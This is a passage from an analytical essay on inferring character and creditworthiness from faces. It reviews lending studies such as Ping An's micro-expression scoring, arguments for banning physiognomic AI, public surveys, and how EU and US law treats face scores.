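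*Smiles in Profiles* separates the fixed features in a profile picture, such as age and sex, from those a borrower can change, such as a smile. If a lender's model rewarded smiling, applicants could soon learn to smile in their photos.

### What a face adds to the file

A bank usually knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history before it looks at a photograph, so it needs to know how much the face improves a prediction that already uses all three.

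Suppose the file alone lets a lender pick the defaulter from a mixed pair 75 per cent of the time, and the face alone 55 per cent. If the scores follow bell curves, the average file scores of people who default and people who repay are 0.95 standard deviations apart, and their average face scores are 0.18 apart. If the two scores are unrelated within each group, the gaps combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

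√(0.95² + 0.18²) = 0.97

With a gap of 0.97, the lender would be right 75.4 per cent of the time. The face adds less than half a percentage point, and would usually add even less if it mostly showed things already in the file, such as age. Duarte and colleagues showed that the link between looks and default remains after their controls, but they did not show how many more defaults a lender could predict by using looks.

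Researchers at Peking University made this comparison in *What's in a Face?*, using data from a Chinese company whose loans averaged about 1,400 yuan for 55 days. They trained a network on 75,000 of its borrowers. The network received the positions of 81 points on each face instead of pictures, so brightness and sharpness could not affect it. A second model used 54 variables from each borrower's file, including phone bills, a consumer credit score called Zhima and the number of recent applications to other lenders. A third model used both the file and the face score.

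| Information used | Borrowers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | about 77% |
| File only | 78.6% |
| Face only | 80.5% |
| File and face | 87.2% |

On these figures, using the file improves on approving everyone by less than two percentage points, and adding the face gains more than eight, which is hard to believe. The researchers' other figures imply that the face network caught about 80 per cent of defaulters and wrongly flagged only 19 per cent of the people who repaid. By the bell-curve arithmetic, it would pick the defaulter from a mixed pair about 88 per cent of the time. On the same measure, Wang and Kosinski's model reached 81 per cent for men's sexual orientation from one photograph each, and their subjects had reason to signal it.

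Some of the gain may come from the design of the test. The face network learned from 75,000 loans, but the model that used the file learned from only 9,929. The company had also turned some applicants down, and the researchers used machine learning to predict whether they would have repaid. If the tests included these applicants, the results partly measured how well one model agreed with another. Because the loans were so short, some customers may have borrowed repeatedly, and their faces may have been in both the training data and the test. A lender that wanted to rely on the result would have to rule out this overlap, then repeat the comparison with both models trained on the same loans and tested on later ones.

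In *What's in a Face?*, 250 students also each decided whether to approve 120 applications, and seeing the borrowers' faces did not improve their decisions. The students considered beautiful people, formally dressed people and people who looked like themselves more creditworthy, but none of these traits predicted repayment. They gave too little weight to glasses, although borrowers who wore them were about 13 percentage points more likely to repay. When they saw only the file, the students were right about 60 per cent of the time, whereas approving everyone would have been right 77 per cent of the time.

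Another Chinese study, *基于大规模数据分析的融合面部特征的信用风险预测模型* (2022), used data from an internet lender in Nanjing. Its model, given facial features as well as loan history, predicted default better than a traditional model. Loan history is only part of an ordinary credit file, so this too is an easier test than a well-informed bank would set.

### Ping An and micro-expressions

Ping An, a Chinese insurance and finance group, is the best-documented lender to analyse applicants' faces, and it has used them for at least three purposes. In 2016 it adopted face recognition to confirm identity as part of a lending system. According to Biometric Update's *Chinese app developer releases facial recognition based lending platform*, the system could process a loan application in six minutes and tell twins apart.

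By 2018 Ping An was also looking for fraud. Its software scanned applicants for 54 "micro-expressions", involuntary movements such as rapid blinking that often last less than a tenth of a second. Lee Yuansiong, a deputy chief executive, said in Technology Times' *Chinese banks start scanning borrowers’ facial movements* (2018) that the technology had reduced credit losses by 60 per cent. The company did not base loan decisions on micro-expressions alone.

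The third purpose is closer to judging creditworthiness. Ping An describes a robot that interviews applicants by video and assesses whether they qualify for a loan. It uses face recognition and micro-expression analysis, and checks whether a second face has appeared or someone has swapped faces. An affiliate, OneConnect, displayed a micro-expression product at a Shanghai conference. In *PingAn unveils frontier technology for the financial, health-care sectors*, Li connects this product with assessing applicants' honesty.

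All the performance figures come from the company. Besides the 60 per cent fall in losses, a press report reposted by Low gives 500 billion yuan of loans made with the technology and an approval time cut from five days to two hours. The approval time measures only speed. The fall in losses is hard to interpret without knowing what Ping An compared it with, and much of it could have come from better identity checks, which stop people from borrowing in someone else's name. TechNode's *Chinese banks start scanning borrowers’ facial movements* (2018) noted that academics were still debating whether micro-expression systems were reliable.

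Chang, Dai and colleagues, in *A good sketch is better than a long speech*, analysed videos of people applying for consumer loans. Applicants who showed more happiness in their micro-expressions were less likely to fall behind on payments, and those who showed more fear were more likely to. They think expressions may reflect how adequate and certain an applicant's future income is. That is plausible, since someone who doubts that she can repay may look afraid. But her fear would then be evidence about her finances that month, not her character, and a nervous applicant with a secure job might score just as badly.

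Ping An could test the scores by recording them for several months without showing them to anyone who decides on loans, then checking whether they improved on predictions of default based on the file. It would also have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, because otherwise it would never learn which of them would have repaid.

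## Should trait inference from faces be banned?

Even if a careful test showed that faces improved a lender's predictions of default, the lender would still have to decide whether to use faces, and legislators would have to decide whether to allow it. Some people would ban face scores altogether. Others would allow a score once its seller has proved that it works for the intended use. A third group defends research on faces, or argues that a weak score may still be more accurate than a person's judgment at a glance.

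### The case for prohibition

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, call for the abolition of physiognomic AI. They define it as software that infers or ranks people's body composition, protected class status, character, capabilities or future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The definition covers emotion recognition and judgements from voice or gait as well as trait inference from faces, and they count facial recognition as a subclass.

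They argue that ranking people's character by their looks is oppressive and unjust, and that safeguards such as consent, opt-outs and human review make matters worse by making the practice seem respectable. They ask readers to imagine officials throughout public life measuring skulls with calipers, and then a reform that assigns each official a supervisor. The reform would let the skull-measuring continue and treat it as a problem of procedure.

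They would prefer to use consumer protection law, with legislatures declaring physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have to challenge each product separately and argue over the seller's evidence. There are loose precedents. Azusa, California, outlawed practicing phrenology (reading character from the skull) for a fee, and Georgia lets its counties ban it along with fortune-telling. In 2020, Washington State legislators proposed a ban on using AI to infer people's character, state of mind or employability in places open to the public.

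Stark and Hutson also call reliable judgements of character from appearance "epistemologically impossible". That goes further than the evidence, since Kosinski's standardised photographs did contain a faint signal of political views, and it is hard to prove that no trait could ever be detected this way. Their moral argument does not depend on the claim. A more practical problem is that the definition, read literally, seems to cover a program that judges a pianist's ability from a video of her hands, so a legislature would have to narrow it.

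### Proof first

The middle position would let someone sell a face score only after showing that it works for a stated purpose, somewhat as with medicines. For hiring, the seller would need a measure of job performance that did not come from people's reactions to faces. The seller would also have to show that the score adds something to what the employer already knows. HireVue's facial analysis failed this second test, by the company's own account.

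American employment law contains a partial version of this rule. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employer whose test screens out a disproportionate share of a protected group has had to show that the test relates to the job. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. An employer whose face score rejects every race and sex at the same rate does not have to show that the score relates to the job, even if it is useless.

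A general requirement that sellers prove validity would address Stark and Hutson's worry about endless disputes, because an unproven product would stay off the market. They would presumably reply that a product that passed would still be unjust, and would now be certified as valid.

### Research, and the comparison with people

Research on trait inference from faces is easier to defend than commercial use. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a model of mug shots to show how strongly judges react to a defendant's face, and Wolfe's group had to test CLIP's impressions of faces to find its stereotypes. A law against building any such model would stop this work too. Stark and Hutson conclude that these systems should not be deployed, so the two sides may be closer on research than their language suggests. These reasons for allowing research do not justify selling the systems.

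The argument for using face scores is that a manager without software will still look at the applicant, and people who judge character from faces do about as well as chance. A model whose scores correlate at 0.2 with the trait does better, and an auditor can test it on thousands of faces, which would be impractical with a manager. Stark and Hutson answer that phrenologists also promised to remove prejudice from the courts, and that "physiognomic AI is to debiasing as guns are to disarming". This history is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show whether a given model is less biased than a given manager.

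I think the better reply is that the employer can remove photographs from applications and hold the first interview by voice. This costs almost nothing and removes the manager's bias about faces at that stage without adding a machine's. A face score compares well with the manager's judgement only where people cannot avoid seeing the face, and even there it would add to her impression rather than replace it, because she still meets the applicant.

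### What better accuracy would change

The simplest objection to most face scores today is that they are false, or carry so little information that selling them is a kind of deception. This objection depends entirely on the evidence, so it would not apply to a score that tracked honesty closely.

A score that is right on average can still be unfair to individuals, which is the objection to statistical discrimination. If a model's score correlates at 0.20 with conscientiousness, then by Dunlap's formula about 44% of the people it places below average are really above average. The figure is 33% at a correlation of 0.50, which is well above the best result in Kachur's study, and 20% at 0.80. Better accuracy would reduce the number of people wronged, but some would remain at any level a developer could plausibly reach.

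Defenders can argue that institutions judge people by averages all the time. Employers favour certain universities, and insurers charge young drivers more. An objection to judging people by their faces therefore has to rest on something particular to faces. An applicant worked for her degree, but she didn't earn her facial features and can't change them by working harder (Guenzel and colleagues worry about the effect on incentives). Age is unearned too, but drivers outgrow the higher premium. An applicant also has the same face at every employer, and employers may all buy the same software, so she may get the same score everywhere. These objections apply even if the score is accurate, but they could be outweighed, since few people would refuse a near-perfect warning of a massacre because it came from a face.

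The privacy objection, by contrast, grows stronger as the software improves. A person can decline a questionnaire or lie on it, but she cannot easily hide her face, so a model that could identify gay men from passport photographs would be very dangerous. Consent offers limited protection, since an applicant who needs the job cannot easily refuse. Inferring less sensitive traits, such as extraversion, does less harm, but people still lose the choice of what to reveal about themselves.

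A ban that rests only on poor validity would therefore need revisiting if the evidence changed. A ban on inferring sexual orientation would not.

### What the public accepts

Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,745 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*. About half read that an advertising company used software to judge social media users from a portrait and show them more suitable products. The others read that an employer used it, along with other assessments, to choose among applicants. Everyone rated whether the software should make each of eight inferences, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), and wrote a reason for each rating.

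The respondents rejected judgements of intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability in both settings. Likability, for example, averaged 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring. Opinion on visible features depended on the use. Inferring skin colour averaged 2.88 for advertising, which is mild approval, but 4.19 for hiring, and gender, glasses and emotional expression showed the same pattern. The researchers asked some people whether an inference was "fair" and others whether it was "reasonable" or "responsible", and the wording made no significant difference.

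Among people who objected to the four character judgements in hiring, 75 per cent wrote that a face cannot show such things, and only about 6 per cent mentioned harm. Among those who objected to the visible features in hiring, half said that the information was irrelevant to the job. Proof of accuracy might therefore win over many opponents of trait scores, though nobody asked them whether it would. Some supporters did not care much about accuracy. Of those who approved of character judgements in hiring, 55 per cent said that the trait mattered for the job, and only 22 per cent said that the software could detect it.

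People who know more about AI seem to feel much the same. *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) compared 122 graduate and doctoral students of AI in Europe, who had taken a test of their knowledge, with 122 of the earlier American respondents who knew little about it. AI competence had no effect on the ratings. The two groups also differed in age and country, so the researchers added 102 European undergraduates without much AI knowledge, and the result held. The AI-competent respondents were all students, and developers who sell face scores might answer differently.

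Respondents gave all of these answers about software in general, without seeing a portrait or a score. The answers contrast oddly with most Americans' confidence that they can read kindness in a face. Perhaps people trust their own judgment more than software.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires checks on others. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report also describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

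One ban in the EU's AI Act covers software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. A criminality score computed from a photograph alone fits that description. The word "solely" leaves a gap, which the European Commission tries to narrow in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025). Any other information in the assessment has to be real, substantial and meaningful, so police could not escape the ban by adding a token detail. The ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment of someone whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime. Police therefore could not lawfully scan a crowd for criminal faces, but a face score in the file of an existing suspect might be legal, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Freshfields (2025)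 notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Another ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A third covers sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Neither ban includes character. The emotion ban therefore stops an employer from using software to read happiness in an employee's smile but not conscientiousness in her resting face, even though a smile is much better evidence of happiness than a resting face is of conscientiousness.

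The ban on social scoring might cover some of these products, because it extends to "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. It applies only when the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission gives the example of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan. The evaluation must also cover "a certain period of time", and the Commission suggests that a one-off rating is not enough. The ban may therefore not cover a score from a single photograph, though it might cover one based on photographs taken over several years.

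| Use of a face score | Position in the EU, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicting crime from the face alone | Banned |
| Inferring emotions at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring an individual's politics or sexual orientation | Banned |
| Rating a job applicant's personality | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Rating a borrower's trustworthiness | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027; consumer credit law also applies |
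| Personality scores for dating, advertising or social robots | Generally allowed, with a duty to tell people |

Software for choosing job applicants or judging creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so its makers must manage risks, document the system, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it keeps up to date. The Omnibus also added bans, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material.

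From the same date, lenders, unlike most private employers, will also have to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has separately given EU-funded AI researchers a method for judging effects on rights, which flags credit scoring. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and does not average across rights.

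The high-risk rules don't forbid face scores as such. Developers must declare how accurate their system is, but a company whose labels are recruiters' ratings could truthfully declare that it predicts those ratings very well. However, the Act also requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure, and an inspector who took that duty seriously could ask for evidence that the ratings measure conscientiousness.

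The Consumer Credit Directive is a bigger obstacle to using face scores for consumer loans. It requires lenders to judge creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from taking information from social networks. The shape of a borrower's face probably does not qualify as relevant financial information.

Dating services, advertisers and makers of social robots have the most freedom. The Act mentions personality traits among the categories that software may use to sort people by their biometric data. Anyone who uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. Transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so research on faces can continue.

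### The United States

No federal statute bans trait inference from faces, and the closest state laws mostly regulate consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get written permission before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, forbids it to sell or otherwise profit from the data, and lets individuals sue. The act does little to limit what the company may infer from the scan. Stark and Hutson want states to copy the act and add physiognomic AI to the practices it forbids.

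Illinois also has a law, in force since 2020, that requires employers using AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain what kinds of characteristics the software evaluates, and get their consent. Since January 2026 the state's Human Rights Act has also barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. None of the three laws requires an employer's AI scores to predict anything.

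A job applicant has challenged face analysis under an older law, Massachusetts's ban on employers using lie detectors on applicants. He sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue interview, alleging that software had analysed his facial expressions to help judge his integrity and that this amounted to an illegal lie detector test. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the parties later settled, so no court decided whether scoring a face counts as a lie detector test.
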